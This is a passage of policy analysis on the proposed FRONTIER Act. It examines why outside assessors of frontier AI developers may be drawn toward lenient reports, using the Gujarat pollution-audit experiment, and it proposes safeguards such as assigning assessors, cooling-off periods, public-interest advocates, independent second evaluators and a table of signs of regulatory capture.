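### Testing the safeguards

The FRONTIER Act would have each very large developer hire its own outside assessor. Suppose such a contract earns the assessor $10 million a year in profit and normally lasts five more years. A critical report gives the developer a 20% chance of switching to another firm. A lenient report has a 5% chance of costing the assessor its licence, which is worth $100 million:

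Expected cost of a critical report = 20% × $50 million = $10 million

Expected cost of a lenient report = 5% × $100 million = $5 million

An assessor earns more by being lenient if the developer can switch to another assessor. The government could make honest reports more profitable by catching more than 10% of lenient ones, or by choosing the assessor itself so that the developer could not switch. The developer could still pay for the assessment through a common fund.

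A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this approach. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned some factories to a new system, in which auditors were allocated at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and had their work checked by repeat measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new one, they reported far more honestly, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. Repeat tests of AI would also need more skill, because judging a model is harder than measuring smoke.

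Fathom favours competition among assessors, which should improve their methods. But if developers choose their own assessors, competition may also reward the most lenient ones. Assigning assessors to developers would keep several firms in business without letting them compete on leniency.

Cooling-off periods limit what officials may do after they leave. After Baker moved to Comcast, the rules barred her from lobbying the FCC for two years but left her free to lobby Congress. A two-year ban on all industry jobs would close that gap, but it would cost an engineer who could earn $1 million a year about $2 million, and few would join the agency on those terms. Barring former officials only from contacting their old colleagues or working for companies they had supervised would deter fewer recruits.

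Favouritism is easier to detect when a regulator publishes its reasons. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, each emergency order under the bill must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. Large developers must also publish their audit reports, but may redact trade secrets and security details. Redactions could hide a weak audit, so someone independent should be able to read the full version.

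That reader could be a public-interest advocate. Many American states already fund an office to represent customers when a utility asks to raise prices. An equivalent for AI would have staff with security clearance, access to unredacted reports and the right to challenge an approval. Moss and Carpenter also list "devil's advocates" inside agencies, whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. Either could become a formality if officials did not have to answer objections in writing.

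A second evaluator helps only if it works independently. Suppose each of two evaluators misses 20% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. If they run the same tests on data from the developer, they will miss nearly the same models, and the share missed by both will stay close to 20%. Government testers could provide the second evaluation, using methods that the developer had not seen.

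In its yearly review of the assessors, the Government Accountability Office should publish how often each assessor finds a serious problem, how much of its income comes from one client, and how many clients leave after a critical report. A review that discussed the assessors' independence only in general terms would give Congress little to act on. With so few developers, a single year's figures might mean nothing, so the office would also have to follow individual cases.

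### Signs of capture

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers drop assessors after critical reports | High fees or slow work | How often they drop assessors after favourable reports |
| Government tests find dangers that private assessors missed | Testing methods have improved | Repeating both tests on the same version of the model |
| A rule closely follows one company's draft | It was the best draft available | Whether officials also kept terms the company opposed |
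| Managers repeatedly overrule technical staff after a company complains | The staff were too cautious | Written reasons, and what later happened to the models |
| No new company reaches the frontier | Training costs too much | Whether any company gave up while waiting for approval |
| Emergency orders mostly affect one company's rivals | Their models are more dangerous | How officials treated similar faults elsewhere |

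The regulator should start collecting this information in its first year, before anyone knows which company it will embarrass. The Government Accountability Office or another outside body should hold a copy, because a captured regulator would have little reason to publish it.
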